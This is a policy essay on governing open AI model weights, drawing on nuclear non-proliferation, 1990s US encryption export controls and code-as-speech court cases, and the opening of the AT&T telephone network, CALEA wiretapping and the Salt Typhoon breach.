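In March 1963 President John F. Kennedy said that a president in the 1970s might face a world with 15, 20 or 25 nuclear powers. More than sixty years later, about ten countries have built nuclear weapons: the five that the Non-Proliferation Treaty recognises as nuclear-weapon states, plus Israel, India, South Africa, Pakistan and North Korea. South Africa later dismantled its weapons and joined the treaty.

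The inspection system probably deserves part of the credit, but it is hard to say how much. Kennedy was giving a warning, and nobody can observe what would have happened without the treaty. Some countries did not build nuclear weapons because they had a powerful ally or because that ally objected. Takubo and von Hippel report that South Korea began to pursue a nuclear option but stopped under American pressure and after political change at home. None of the ten countries that built nuclear weapons did so while inspectors had access to all its nuclear material. Inspection may have deterred other countries from building weapons, or governments that wanted a bomb may only have avoided inspection. India, Israel and Pakistan stayed outside the treaty. North Korea joined, expelled the inspectors in 2002, announced its withdrawal in 2003 and tested a weapon in 2006.

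India's first nuclear test, in May 1974, exposed the weakness of the early bargain. The plutonium came from a research reactor that Canada had supplied and that used American heavy water. India had promised to use the reactor for peaceful purposes, but the agreement predated the IAEA and gave inspectors no right of entry. India called the test a peaceful nuclear explosion. Takubo and von Hippel describe India's nominally civilian reprocessing programme as cover for acquiring the option to build a weapon.

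Exporting countries responded by forming the Nuclear Suppliers Group, which coordinates what its members will sell. Under its later guidelines, reproduced by the Turkish research centre EDAM (2012), suppliers should not transfer enrichment or reprocessing technology unless the buyer belongs to the treaty and fully complies with it. Suppliers thus stopped accepting a promise of peaceful use as sufficient for the most dangerous equipment.

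The Khan network evaded the supplier countries' export controls. Abdul Qadeer Khan, a Pakistani metallurgist, worked in the early 1970s for a Dutch subcontractor of Urenco, a European enrichment company. He returned to Pakistan in 1975 with designs for centrifuges, the fast-spinning machines that enrich uranium, and with knowledge of the firms that made the parts. Pakistan used both to build an enrichment plant. From the late 1980s, Khan and his associates sold centrifuge technology to Iran, North Korea and Libya, until the seizure of a shipment to Libya in 2003 exposed the trade.

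Khan's drawings were as easy to copy as any other document. In 2007 the Swiss government destroyed bomb designs and other files that it had seized from a family of engineers who had worked with Khan, and prosecutors later found copies in their own archive. But designs alone were not enough to enrich uranium. Libya received a bomb design and ordered thousands of centrifuges, yet it never got an enrichment plant running. Its engineers needed special metals, precise machining and years of practice, so governments could still obstruct a programme after the designs had spread.

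### What inspectors could not see

The accounts cover only what a country declares. In the early 1990s, inspectors discovered undeclared material and activities in states that had accepted full safeguards, most famously Iraq. The IAEA then began checking whether declarations were complete as well as correct, and in 1997 it adopted the Additional Protocol, a supplementary agreement that gives inspectors more information and wider access. According to the EEAS, the European Union's diplomatic service, the agency has concluded for 75 states that all nuclear material remains in peaceful use, and is still evaluating another 63 states with the protocol in force.

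Inspectors have had difficulty with both kinds of check in Iran. The IAEA concluded that Iran had run an undeclared nuclear programme until the early 2000s, and that some of the work used undeclared material. It could not determine whether that material was still outside safeguards. After attacks on Iranian nuclear sites in June 2025, inspectors also lost access to the affected facilities, which held declared material they had once verified. In June 2026 the head of the IAEA told its board that the agency had lost continuity of knowledge of this material. Dawn's *UN nuclear watchdog says it has been unable to inspect Iranian facilities* (2026) describes a confidential IAEA report from the same month in which the agency said it could not give the size, composition or location of Iran's enriched uranium.

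War does not always have this effect, which depends on whether inspectors can get in. The Australian Embassy and Permanent Mission to the United Nations, Vienna, noted that inspectors had done enough work in Ukraine to reach a conclusion about its nuclear material for 2025.

The political bargain is also under strain. The treaty's review conference ended in deadlock over Iran in May 2026, after similar failures in 2015 and 2022 (Goodman, 2026, *The 11th NPT Review Conference ends with a whimper*). Six months later, Khotcholava (2026), in *The fault lines that persist six months on*, found continuing disputes over disarmament, non-proliferation and peaceful uses, the three parts of the original bargain.

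### Chips as the counterpart of uranium

If nobody can account for the file, governments might account for the hardware that produces it. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim et al., 2024) compares the production of AI models with that of nuclear material. Miners dig up uranium ore, mills turn it into a concentrate called yellowcake, and enrichment plants produce material for reactors or weapons. In AI, factories turn raw materials into chips, and data centres use the chips to train models that may or may not be dangerous. Both processes are slow and expensive and rely on large facilities that an authority could monitor.

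Chips are in some ways easier to control than nuclear materials and equipment. Each of the dual-use goods that the Nuclear Suppliers Group oversees has between 6 and 59 manufacturers, whereas some steps in making advanced chips depend on a single company. Chips are also separate objects that can carry serial numbers, so an inspector could count them like fuel assemblies, without the measurement error involved in accounting for plutonium at a plant.

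Unlike nuclear material, chips give off no radiation, so radiation detectors at borders cannot find smuggled ones. Counting chips also does not reveal what their owner is computing, because the same chips can train a weather model or a model that writes software exploits, whereas highly enriched uranium has few uses.

Sastry and colleagues also acknowledge that a chip resembles a centrifuge more than it resembles uranium, because it does the processing. Inspectors can weigh and lock up the material that a centrifuge produces, but a training run produces a file. They find "no obvious parallels in nuclear proliferation to the release of model weights". A country that knows how a bomb works still has to produce the material, whereas someone who downloads published weights skips the expensive training and needs only moderate expertise to use the model.

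A rough calculation shows how much computing that person saves. Regulators have often used 10²⁶ arithmetic operations as the threshold for extra scrutiny of a training run. Producing one word fragment takes about two operations per parameter, so a model that uses a trillion parameters needs some 2 × 10¹⁵ operations for a 1,000-fragment answer. A training run at the threshold therefore takes as much computing as 50 billion such answers. Control over chips could still limit how many copies someone runs at once, which matters for large-scale misuse, but it could not restore the barrier that training provided.

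Sastry and colleagues conclude that governments should act before dangerous weights become widely available, and that developers should protect closed weights from theft. They also expect chip controls to weaken over time, as progress in hardware and software makes a given level of ability cheaper to reach.

### Proposals for a chip treaty

Since then, several researchers have proposed institutions based on the comparison. O'Keefe's 2024 proposal, "Chips for Peace", borrows directly from Eisenhower's exchange. As Hatz summarises it, participating states would regulate their most advanced AI developers, share the benefits of AI widely, and together restrict the supply of chips and other essential inputs to states that stayed out. In 2025 Hendrycks and colleagues proposed securing chips and protecting model weights to keep dangerous AI from rogue actors, as part of a broader strategy based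 on deterrence.

*Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (Belfield, 2024) proposes the closest counterpart to the treaty. An International AI Agency would promote access to AI and monitor how countries regulate their developers. Under a "Secure Chips Agreement", only countries that met its standards could import the most advanced chips. The agreement would begin with unique identifiers and a registry of chips, then add records of each change of ownership and random audits. Later, features built into the chips could help with enforcement. Belfield assumes that the most capable models will keep requiring enormous computing power, and concedes that the case would be much weaker if better algorithms or training spread across many sites changed this.

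None of these plans had produced a treaty by December 2026, and the United States had both tightened and loosened its own controls on chip exports. It has restricted exports of advanced chips to China since 2022. In January 2025 the Biden administration issued a rule that would have required licences for exports to most of the world, with easier terms for close allies, but the Trump administration announced in May that it would rescind the rule. In December 2025 President Trump said that Nvidia, the leading chip designer, could sell its H200 chips to approved customers in China, with 25 per cent of the proceeds going to the US government. Under this arrangement the government is paid for access to the chips, whereas the Non-Proliferation Treaty offered access to nuclear technology in return for inspection.

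The politics of the original treaty may explain why progress is slow. Boudreaux and colleagues, whom Hatz discusses, argue that the treaty became possible only when the United States and the Soviet Union were vulnerable to each other and both wanted to stop more countries from getting the bomb. They doubt that the major powers will reach a similar deal on AI until those powers agree on what a stable balance would look like. Countries without the technology may also see an arrangement run by those that have it as a way to keep them behind, a complaint made against the nuclear treaty throughout its history.

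A chip agreement could still affect open weights if suppliers attached conditions to their sales. As a nuclear precedent, South Korea's agreement with the United States required it to get American consent before reprocessing used fuel that contained uranium enriched in the United States. Belfield proposes that regulators eventually use independent tests to decide whether a developer may deploy a high-risk model. A supplier could require chip buyers to accept such a review, including a decision on whether they may publish the weights.

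This would apply the control before publication, when it can still work, but only to developers who need that supplier. Sastry and colleagues point out that American export controls already give other countries a reason to build a chip industry without American inputs. Leaving someone out would also do more harm than in the nuclear case. India's plutonium armed only India, whereas a model published by one developer outside the agreement is available in every country that joined it.

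## US export controls on encryption in the 1990s

Encryption scrambles a message so that only someone with a secret number, called a key, can read it. By the 1990s it came as software as well as hardware, so US officials trying to keep strong encryption from foreigners had to control something that anyone could copy. The controls still affected which encryption most people used for much of the decade, and the government lifted most of them in January 2000.

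### Why software counted as a munition

Reading other countries' messages had helped the Allies win the Second World War, and the US government wanted to keep doing it. A State Department official, quoted by a federal appeals court in *Bernstein v. USDOJ* (9th Cir. 1999), warned that the spread of encryption products would help foreign intelligence targets hide information vital to American security, and that terrorists and drug smugglers could use them too. The State Department therefore listed encryption as a munition, alongside tanks and missiles. Exporters needed the department's permission, but Americans could use any encryption they liked at home. The National Security Agency (NSA), which intercepts foreign communications, advised on the export applications.

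From 1992, software companies could get quick approval to export mass-market programs with encryption keys of up to 40 bits. Banks could often obtain stronger encryption. Netscape, which made the leading web browser of the mid-1990s, offered a 128-bit version to Americans and a 40-bit version to everyone else.

A key of *n* bits is one of 2ⁿ possible numbers, so each extra bit doubles the work of trying them all. A 40-bit key has about 1.1 trillion possible values, and a machine that tests a billion keys a second can try them all in about 18 minutes. At the same speed, trying every 56-bit key takes about 2.3 years, and trying every 128-bit key takes about 10²² years, hundreds of billions of times the age of the universe.

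In August 1995 the French researcher Damien Doligez broke one of Netscape's 40-bit sessions in eight days, using about 120 workstations and a few larger computers. Few people could test a billion keys a second at the time. Three years later the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, spent less than $250,000 on a machine that tried about 90 billion keys a second and found a 56-bit key in 56 hours.

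Lotus, a software company owned by IBM, reached a compromise with the government in 1996. The international version of its email program, Notes, used 64-bit keys but attached 24 of the bits to each message in a form that only the NSA could read. This left the NSA with 40 bits to search, while anyone else had to search all 64, which is about 17 million times as much work.

### From PGP to the rules of 2000

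In June 1991 Philip Zimmermann, a programmer in Colorado, released Pretty Good Privacy (PGP), a free program for encrypting email. It used public-key encryption, in which each user publishes a key that others use to encrypt messages to them and keeps secret the key that decrypts those messages, so correspondents do not have to share a secret beforehand. Copies soon reached the internet and other countries. In 1993 the US Customs Service began investigating whether Zimmermann had exported a munition without a licence. Prosecutors closed the case in January 1996 without charging him.

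Meanwhile, PGP kept spreading. In 1995 MIT Press published its source code as a book. Volunteers in Europe scanned more than 6,000 printed pages of a later version's code and rebuilt the program from them.

The Clinton administration tried to offer strong encryption that investigators could still decrypt. In April 1993 it announced the Clipper chip, which would encrypt telephone calls with an 80-bit key. Two government agencies would each hold half of each chip's key, and investigators with legal authority could obtain both halves and listen. In 1994 Matt Blaze, a researcher at AT&T, found that users could forge the data that identified a chip to investigators, because only a 16-bit checksum protected it. A computer needed less than an hour on average to find a forgery that passed the check. Clipper's larger problem was that few customers wanted a telephone to which the government held a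 key. Hardly anyone outside government bought one, and the plan had failed by 1996.

In late 1996 President Clinton moved nonmilitary encryption from the State Department to the Commerce Department, which regulates dual-use goods. It no longer counted as a munition, but Commerce still required licences for most exports to every country except Canada. Companies could export 56-bit products for two years if they promised to develop "key recovery", a successor to Clipper in which someone other than the user keeps a way to decrypt the data. Commerce dropped that condition in 1998. In January 2000 it let companies sell retail encryption of any strength to most of the world, excluding countries under American embargo, after a single technical review.

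### Why the government gave way

The controls had cost US companies sales to foreign competitors. In 1999 researchers at George Washington University counted 805 encryption products from 35 countries outside the United States, and at least 167 of them used strong encryption. In Australia, Eric Young had co-written a free software library that let web servers anywhere use 128-bit keys. Thirty-three countries agreed on common export limits in December 1998, but Germany announced the following June that it would encourage the use of strong encryption.

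Online shopping and banking gave ordinary businesses a reason to want strong encryption and gave American software companies a reason to lobby for it. By 1999, 258 of the 435 members of the House of Representatives had co-sponsored a bill to lift most of the controls.

The courts added pressure, though how much is unclear. In May 1999 the Ninth Circuit ruled that the restrictions on encryption source code were unconstitutional, and that September the White House announced that it would relax export controls on encryption. By then the government had loosened the rules several times for commercial reasons. The ruling probably had more influence on one part of the new policy, the freedom to post source code, which mattered more to academics than to software companies.

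Copying played a smaller part in ending the controls than PGP's fame suggests. PGP was available abroad from 1991, yet the controls lasted almost nine more years because they worked on companies. Netscape and Microsoft had to obey federal law, and most people used whatever encryption came with their software. Copying defeated the controls on free programs almost immediately, but ending the controls on commercial programs took foreign competition and domestic demand.

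### What the delay bought, and what it cost

Those nine years are the best argument that the policy worked. In 1996 a National Research Council committee, 13 of whose 16 members had clearance to hear secret evidence, recommended relaxing the controls gradually and keeping some of them. It described delaying the spread of strong encryption as one of the controls' main purposes. By that standard the controls had some success, since much foreign traffic remained easy to read while the NSA looked for other methods. Documents that Edward Snowden leaked in 2013 describe an NSA programme that cost about $250 million a year and included efforts to weaken commercial encryption products. The agency had evidently adapted, but outsiders cannot tell how much useful intelligence the delay produced.

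The old export rules were still weakening web security in 2015. To comply with them, programmers had built weak "export-grade" options into the software that secures web connections, and many servers still accepted these options. In March of that year researchers disclosed a flaw called FREAK. An attacker who intercepted a connection could change the browser's request for a strong key into a request for an export-grade one. The server then sent a 512-bit RSA key, which many browsers accepted because of a bug. Attackers break RSA keys by factoring a large number, which is much faster than trying every key. By 2015 they could factor a 512-bit number within hours using about $100 of rented computing. About a quarter of all secure web servers were vulnerable.

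Two months later, researchers disclosed Logjam, a similar flaw in another method of agreeing on keys. Among the million most popular sites, it affected about 8 per cent of those with secure connections. After roughly a week of computation in advance, the researchers could break individual connections in about a minute. Both flaws exposed Americans as well as foreigners, fifteen years after export rules had stopped requiring the weak options.

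### The published exclusion

Under the published exclusion, American export controls generally do not cover software and technical information that someone has made public without restricting further distribution, for example in a library, at an open conference or on a public website. A licence requirement for such material would achieve little, because foreign governments can read it as easily as Americans can. It would also force Americans to ask permission before publishing.

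Clinton's 1996 order denied this exclusion to encryption software because of what the software could do, rather than any information it conveyed. The order treated exports as potentially harmful even where similar products were available abroad. Posting encryption code on a website that foreigners could reach now counted as exporting it. Printing the code did not, but the government reserved the right to restrict printed code that was easy to scan.

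In 1997, Peter Junger, a law professor in Ohio, wanted to put encryption programs on his course website. Officials told him that he could export a printed textbook chapter containing encryption code, but that he would need a licence to export the book electronically if it contained controlled software (*Junger v. Daley*, Sixth Circuit, 2000).

The Commerce Department extended the exclusion to public encryption source code in stages. From January 2000, people could post such code without a licence or a review if they sent the government a copy or the web address. In 2016 the department removed the code from the export rules entirely once the publisher had given notice, and since 2021 it has required notice only for code that uses non-standard encryption. No court ordered these changes, and the history shows officials can withhold the exclusion from a type of software they consider dangerous.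 They face the same choice when they write export rules for AI models. NCUSCR's *Open or Closed* reports that they briefly applied export controls to two models in June 2026.

### Three rulings on code as speech

As a doctoral student at Berkeley, Daniel Bernstein devised an encryption method called Snuffle and asked the State Department whether he could publish it. Officials replied that he needed a licence for his academic paper, the source code, and a set of instructions that restated the code in English. They exempted the paper only after he sued. A district judge, Marilyn Patel, ruled for him repeatedly, holding that the First Amendment's guarantee of free speech protects source code.

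On 6 May 1999 a three-judge panel of the Ninth Circuit upheld Patel's decision by two votes to one. The majority reasoned that cryptographers use source code to express ideas much as mathematicians use equations. The licensing rules were therefore a prior restraint, a requirement to get official permission before speaking, which American courts rarely allow. Officials could refuse a licence whenever an export seemed inconsistent with national security or foreign policy interests, a standard the majority considered little better than none. They had 90 days to decide, but no deadline applied once they referred a case to the president, and applicants could not challenge the final decision in court. The majority did not rule on object code, the ones and zeros that a computer runs.

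Their opinion has no legal force because the court withdrew it on 30 September 1999 and agreed to rehear the case before a larger group of judges (*Bernstein v. U.S. Dept. of Justice*, 1999). The government changed its rules before the rehearing, and the case returned to Patel. She dismissed it in 2003, after the government indicated that it would not enforce the remaining rules against Bernstein. Other courts have still cited the withdrawn opinion widely, as Rozenshtein (2024) points out in *There Is No General First Amendment Right to Distribute Machine-Learning Model Weights*.

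*Junger* is still binding in the Sixth Circuit, which covers Kentucky, Michigan, Ohio and Tennessee. The judges held in 2000 that the First Amendment protects source code because programmers use it to exchange ideas, just as musicians use scores that most people cannot read. They did not decide whether the export rules were valid, but sent that question back to the lower court because Commerce had just amended the rules. They added that national security might outweigh free speech, but the government would have to show that the harms were real and that its rules would reduce them "in a direct and material way".

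The third case, *Universal City Studios v. Corley* (2001), concerned a program that unlocked the copy protection on DVDs. The Second Circuit, which covers New York, Connecticut and Vermont, agreed that the First Amendment applied to the code but upheld an order against distributing it. According to Rozenshtein, the judges accepted the order because it was neutral about the content of speech and affected speech only incidentally. Under the decision, which remains binding in that circuit, a court can recognise code as speech and still let the government stop people from posting it. The Supreme Court has not decided how the First Amendment applies to source code.

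### Whether weights are speech

Rozenshtein argues that model weights generally do not qualify for First Amendment protection. Programmers write source code partly for other people to read, but even a skilled engineer cannot tell what a model does by reading its billions of weights. Kimi K3's 2.8 trillion weights would fill more than 900 million pages at one character per weight and 3,000 characters per page. Weights mainly direct a machine's response to an input, which makes them more like object code than source code.

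Researchers do learn from studying weights, but Rozenshtein doesn't think that is enough to make weights speech. He borrows an example from another legal scholar, Orin Kerr. Handing someone a padlock may be the best way to explain how it works, but if that made the padlock speech, every object would count as speech.

The difficulty of reading weights does not settle whether the government can restrict sharing them. Nobody reads the numbers in a video file either, yet the government could not ban the film. Rozenshtein similarly agrees that banning a video game would violate the First Amendment, even though he does not consider the game's object code speech. A limit on sharing weights might likewise violate the rights of people who want to use the model. He thinks this rarely matters because most people use closed models or hosted services, but that argument is weaker for users who need a model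 that no supplier can monitor or withdraw.

Much then depends on whether the First Amendment protects what a model produces. In *AI + 1A*, Barthold (2026) argues that it does, because Americans have a right to receive information from any source and because developers make editorial choices when they select training data and set guardrails. Paradis, writing for Lawfare in 2024, went further and called language models themselves a form of "pure speech", while conceding that the point is contestable. Lawfare's *AI Safety Laws Are Not (Necessarily) a First Amendment Problem* makes the opposing case with the example of a chatbot that names Paul as the best Beatle. The user and everyone at the company may disagree, so it is hard to identify a human who is telling another human anything. The article still accepts that some laws on AI systems and their weights could be unconstitutional.

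A regulator could face a First Amendment challenge even after persuading a court that model weights are not protected speech. In *Governing AI R&D*, Mark and Scher (2025) think the First Amendment probably protects a model's algorithms but not its weights, but they also conclude that restricting the release of open models would be a prior restraint.

### Vagle's proposal for licensing

*A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights* (Vagle, October 2026) argues that it is unclear whether weights are speech, but that any system for licensing them should include First Amendment protections either way. Two years earlier, the Center for Democracy and Technology, a civil liberties group, warned NTIA that the government might need to tailor its policies on open models to satisfy the First Amendment (CDT, 2024).

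Congress could require licences for releasing model weights without first resolving whether weights are speech. It would be sensible to write the law so that it has a better chance of surviving if judges later decide that they are. The withdrawn *Bernstein* opinion indicates what to avoid. The law could specify the dangerous abilities that justify refusing a licence, rather than referring vaguely to national security. It could also set a firm deadline for licensing decisions and let developers appeal to a court.

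The licensing deadline would be the hardest part to design. In *Freedman v. Maryland* (1965), a case about film censorship, the Supreme Court required censors either to license a film or to go to court within a short, fixed period. Officials who wrongly clear a film can still prosecute the distributor and limit further showings, but nobody can retrieve dangerous weights that a developer publishes because officials missed a deadline. A licensing law would therefore need judges who could rule quickly on technical evidence, and a brief ban on publication until they did. Judges have sometimes allowed such a ban on security grounds, as in the *Progressive* case.

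If a court applied the *Junger* test, the government would also have to show that refusing the licence for an American model would directly reduce a real harm. That would be difficult if people could already download a similar Chinese model, so marginal risk would be a legal question as well as a policy one.

### How far weights resemble encryption

Anyone can copy model weights or an encryption program at almost no cost, and foreign developers supply both. In a RAND study, *Historical Analogues That Can Inform AI Governance*, Vermeer (2024) finds that nonphysical assets are far harder to govern than physical ones. Vermeer advises caution about applying encryption-style governance to AI that is widely accessible and potentially very dangerous.

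Encryption mainly protects the people who use it. It can hide a criminal's messages, but it cannot help someone break into a hospital's computers, as a capable model can. That the United States relaxed export controls on strong encryption without disaster is therefore weak evidence that publishing powerful model weights would be safe. Weakening encryption also harms more of its users than weakening a model does. Forty-bit keys left every foreign customer less secure, while a model that is worse at writing exploits still works for most purposes, although security staff lose a useful tool.

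Weights also cost far more to create than encryption software. Zimmermann wrote the first version of PGP largely by himself, whereas training a frontier model can cost hundreds of millions of dollars. Few organisations can afford this, and governments know most of them. Export controls on encryption lasted longest against companies of that kind, so a rule that applied before publication could plausibly restrain American AI developers. Once weights are published, the high cost of training no longer helps the regulator. Khawam (2026) similarly argues in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models* that export controls can still work, but only at the right chokepoints.

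## Opening the US telephone network to outside equipment

Americans needed a government licence to export encryption, and for most of the twentieth century they also needed the consent of a private company, AT&T, to attach a device to their own telephones. AT&T argued that outside equipment would harm the network. Between 1956 and 1977 judges and regulators examined that claim, found it partly true, and replaced the ban with technical standards that any manufacturer could try to meet.

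### The ban on foreign attachments

AT&T and its subsidiaries, known together as the Bell System, provided most of the country's local and long-distance service. They also made their own equipment through a subsidiary, Western Electric, and customers rented their telephones. Customers could not connect "foreign attachments", meaning any device the telephone company had not supplied, and the company could cut off anyone who did. Tran's *The Myth of Hush-A-Phone v. United States* traces this ban to customer contracts from 1899. AT&T later wrote it into its tariffs, the terms of service that a telephone company files with regulators and that bind its customers much as a law would.

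### Hush-A-Phone and Carterfone

The Hush-A-Phone was a cup that snapped onto a telephone's mouthpiece so that people nearby could not overhear the speaker. Its manufacturer had sold about 125,000 since 1921, but according to Tran only about 40,000 were still in use in 1950, compared with more than 35 million Bell telephones. AT&T nevertheless told customers and shops that its rules prohibited the device. In December 1948 the manufacturer complained to the Federal Communications Commission (FCC), which regulates interstate telephone service.

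The FCC found that the cup did no physical damage. But the cup muffled speech, so anyone in the country might get a poor call from someone using it. AT&T argued that this was also harm, according to History of Computer Communications, an online history of the industry. The FCC accepted a version of this argument in December 1955, four years after hearing the case.

A federal appeals court overruled the FCC in November 1956. Judge Bazelon (1956), in *Hush-A-Phone Corporation v. United States of America*, pointed out that the cup affected only the two people on the call. Customers could get the same effect by cupping a hand around the mouthpiece, which AT&T did not mind. He held that customers had a right to use their telephones in ways that were "privately beneficial without being publicly detrimental". He also thought it unfair that AT&T could sell a device until the FCC stopped it, while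 a competitor needed the FCC's permission first.

AT&T interpreted the ruling as narrowly as it could. It continued to ban anything that connected electrically to its lines, and it expected proof that other devices were harmless. Thomas Carter, a Texas inventor, faced the revised rules when he marketed the Carterfone, a cradle that linked a telephone call to a two-way radio. An operator placed the telephone's handset in the cradle so that the caller could talk to someone in the field. Carter sold about 3,500 between 1959 and 1966, while AT&T warned its customers not to use them.

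Carter sued AT&T under antitrust law, and the courts referred the technical questions to the FCC. AT&T said it wanted complete control because nobody would be responsible for making the whole system work if customers supplied their own devices, and because independent manufacturers would resist any improvement that made their products obsolete. The FCC's hearing examiner found the Carterfone harmless but wanted to keep the general ban because he feared that other devices would cause serious damage.

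On 26 June 1968 the commissioners struck down the ban altogether. Writing for them in *Use of the Carterfone Device in Message Toll Telephone Service*, Johnson (1968) explained that the ban was defective because it prohibited harmless devices as well as harmful ones. AT&T could still refuse equipment that caused actual harm, and it could set reasonable standards. If it later improved the network and revised those standards, people whose devices no longer complied would have to get them rebuilt or stop using them.

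### From protective boxes to registration

In its reply, reproduced by History of Computer Communications, AT&T called safeguards "essential" for protecting other users. From 1969 it let customers attach their own equipment, but only through a protective device supplied by the telephone company. The charge for this device often exceeded what customers saved by buying equipment elsewhere, according to the 1978 article *Deregulating Telecommunications*.

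The FCC asked the National Academy of Sciences whether such protection was necessary. The academy's panel included executives from AT&T, its research arm Bell Laboratories, and computer and office-equipment companies. *A Technical Analysis of the Common Carrier/User Interconnections Area* (1970) concluded that uncontrolled connection would be harmful. Faulty equipment could put dangerous voltages on the lines, interfere with other people's calls, or send the wrong control signals to the network. But the panel also found that people with ordinary technical skills could understand precise specifications for preventing these harms, and that either AT&T's protective devices or a properly enforced programme of standards would be enough.

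Evidence about whether outside equipment harmed the telephone network was mixed. State regulators, who feared that competition would push up household telephone rates, studied 1,523 cases of trouble and announced in April 1973 that customers' equipment had damaged service. Five weeks later the FCC reported that the same data showed no statistically meaningful difference between customers' equipment and the telephone companies' own. But History of Computer Communications' *The FCC, Jurisdictional Disputes and Direct Connection of CPE* (CPE is equipment on the customer's premises) also describes a case in which AT&T's caution was justified. Phonemate wanted to sell an answering machine without the protective device, and the FCC assumed that a machine powered by four batteries could do no harm, but a design error made it capable of harm. AT&T agreed to supply a protective circuit for Phonemate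 to install in every machine, which suggested that manufacturers could build in the protection themselves.

The FCC adopted that approach nationwide in October 1975. A manufacturer could register a model by showing that it met the FCC's technical specifications, and customers could then plug it directly into the network. New telephones from AT&T had to meet the same specifications. Customers could still use unregistered equipment with a protective device. Telephone companies and state regulators sued, but the Fourth Circuit upheld the programme by two votes to one in *North Carolina Utilities Commission v. Federal Communications Commission* (1977).

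The dissenting judge worried more about money than about damage to the network. Telephone companies overcharged for business equipment to keep household service cheap, and state regulators estimated that competition could cost consumers $360 million to $740 million a year by 1980. The judge called the FCC's course "largely irreversible". The majority replied that states could replace the subsidy, for example by charging businesses more for their lines. The policy would have been hard to undo once millions of people owned their telephones, but anyone could unplug a faulty telephone.

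### Who gained from the open connection

The number of telephone equipment firms nearly doubled between 1967 and 1972, according to *Can Telecommunications Regulation Inform Emerging Regulatory Approaches To Generative AI*, an early 2024 essay by Lawrence. He was policy director of the US Justice Department's antitrust division but wrote in a personal capacity. Lawrence also credits the Carterfone decision with inventions such as the fax machine, the answering machine and the modem. The decision gave such products a legal market, but at least the answering machine already existed, since its manufacturers were complaining to the FCC about AT&T's ban in 1950.

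The number of firms grew before registration, when customers still had to use AT&T's protective devices, so even permission on poor terms attracted competitors. The increase does not measure how much those firms sold. In 1977 the telephone companies could not show the Fourth Circuit that their own equipment sales had fallen since 1969.

AT&T's share of the market for network equipment also fell sharply after the government broke up the Bell System. To settle an antitrust case, AT&T agreed in 1982 to give up its local telephone companies, and the separation took effect in 1984. The local companies bought 92 per cent of their equipment from Western Electric, AT&T's manufacturing arm, in 1982 but only 58 per cent in 1986. This equipment was for their own networks, so the drop probably owes more to their independence from AT&T than to customers' right to plug in their own telephones.

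The Carterfone decision let customers connect outside equipment to AT&T's network, but AT&T kept the wires and switches. The closest equivalent in AI is a rule that lets other companies build products on a closed model. Lawrence makes this comparison and warns that developers could use restrictive licences as AT&T used its ban on outside equipment. Publishing weights goes further, because it gives every user a complete copy of the model.

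A 1956 court settlement that required AT&T to license its patents for free is a better parallel for sharing the technology itself. Research cited by Lawrence found that the settlement increased innovation in other industries but not in telecommunications, where AT&T still decided what could connect to its lines. People who download a model's weights do not depend on the developer in this way.

### Wiretaps on a network with many owners

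By the early 1990s, mobile telephones, digital switches and services such as call forwarding had made it harder for police to carry out court-approved wiretaps. Congress responded in October 1994 with the Communications Assistance for Law Enforcement Act (CALEA). The law requires telephone companies to design their networks so that, with a court order or other lawful authorisation, they can isolate a customer's calls and deliver them to investigators. They must also be able to provide the numbers that the customer dials and receives calls from. Congress authorised $500 million to help the companies modify older equipment.

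The law leaves the technical design to the industry, and a company that follows a published industry standard generally complies. A company has to decrypt customers' messages only if it supplied the encryption and has the information needed to undo it. The government was promoting the Clipper chip at the time to try to gain access to encrypted messages that companies did not have to decrypt.

Lawrence uses this system to answer the worry that open models would be impossible to police. The three largest mobile operators together receive thousands of requests a day from law enforcement agencies and have set up special centres to handle them. Smaller operators respond to requests too. He concludes that a market with several competing providers and many access points can still support effective security if governments and companies invest in it.

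This argument works well for competition but less well for published weights. A telephone company that receives a court order has a known address and still runs the network its customers use. A developer that publishes weights does not run the copies, so it cannot tap them or close a user's account. Companies that host open-weight models for paying customers are more like telephone companies, and a law could require them to keep records or refuse certain users. People who run a model on their own machines are like people who encrypt their own messages, whom CALEA largely does not regulate.

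Another difference is that a wiretap usually begins with a suspect whom investigators have already identified. Lawrence acknowledges that AI providers may have to find malicious users themselves, which means watching many innocent people as well.

### Salt Typhoon

In the autumn of 2024, the public learned that Chinese hackers known as Salt Typhoon had broken into American telephone companies. Ramzanali (2026), a technology policy researcher at Vanderbilt University, told a Senate subcommittee in *Testimony of Asad Ramzanali* that the group is state-sponsored and breached at least eight companies, beginning in 2021. The hackers reached the systems that the companies use for lawful wiretaps. According to Ramzanali, this let them locate telephone users and intercept the calls and texts of prominent people, including Donald Trump, JD Vance and Kamala Harris during the presidential campaign.

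The attack became known months after Lawrence published his essay, and it weakens his example. The companies had cooperated with police for decades but had not kept foreign spies out of the systems they used to do it. The hackers mainly used stolen passwords and known flaws that the companies had not repaired, and no one has reported that they needed more advanced methods, so the attack is not evidence against open networks. The danger came from giving a few systems access to many people's calls and protecting those systems badly. A law that made AI hosting companies store their customers' requests would create a similar target.

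In January 2025 the FCC ruled that CALEA already obliged telephone companies to secure their networks against unlawful access. It also proposed that they adopt plans to manage cybersecurity risks. In November, under a new chairman, the FCC reversed the ruling and relied on the companies' voluntary promises instead. Ramzanali wants the requirement restored, and notes that an FBI official described the threat from Salt Typhoon as ongoing in February 2026.

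### Lessons from the Telecommunications Act of 1996

After the break-up, each local telephone company still had a near-monopoly in its own area. Congress tried to create competition for these companies with the Telecommunications Act of 1996. The Act let customers keep their telephone numbers when they changed companies. It also let competitors lease parts of the existing networks at low, regulated prices, so that they could offer local service without laying their own wires.

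In *Lessons from Telecom Regulation for Tech Competition Policy*, Nuechterlein and Shelanski (2025) consider the rule on telephone numbers a clear success and the leasing rules a disappointment. Both worked at the FCC in the years after the act. They recall a decade of argument over what competitors could lease and at what price, during which courts repeatedly found fault with the FCC's rules. Forced sharing also gave both sides less reason to invest in their own networks. Competition from cable and mobile companies that had built separate networks finally ended the local monopolies.

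Reed Hundt, who chaired the FCC when the act became law, views regulation more favorably. In *The Telecommunications Act of 1996 at 30* (Jamison, Hundt and colleagues, 2026), he defends the FCC's rules on connection and pricing as necessary for competition and proposes a similar commission for AI. Jamison, the volume's editor, replies that such an agency would inevitably freeze a fast-changing industry in place.

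The record supports the critics on leasing, but not on every duty to cooperate. Mobile companies built their own networks, yet few people would have bought a mobile phone that could not call a landline. Nuechterlein and Shelanski themselves say mandatory connection allowed new long-distance companies to compete in the 1970s and 1980s.

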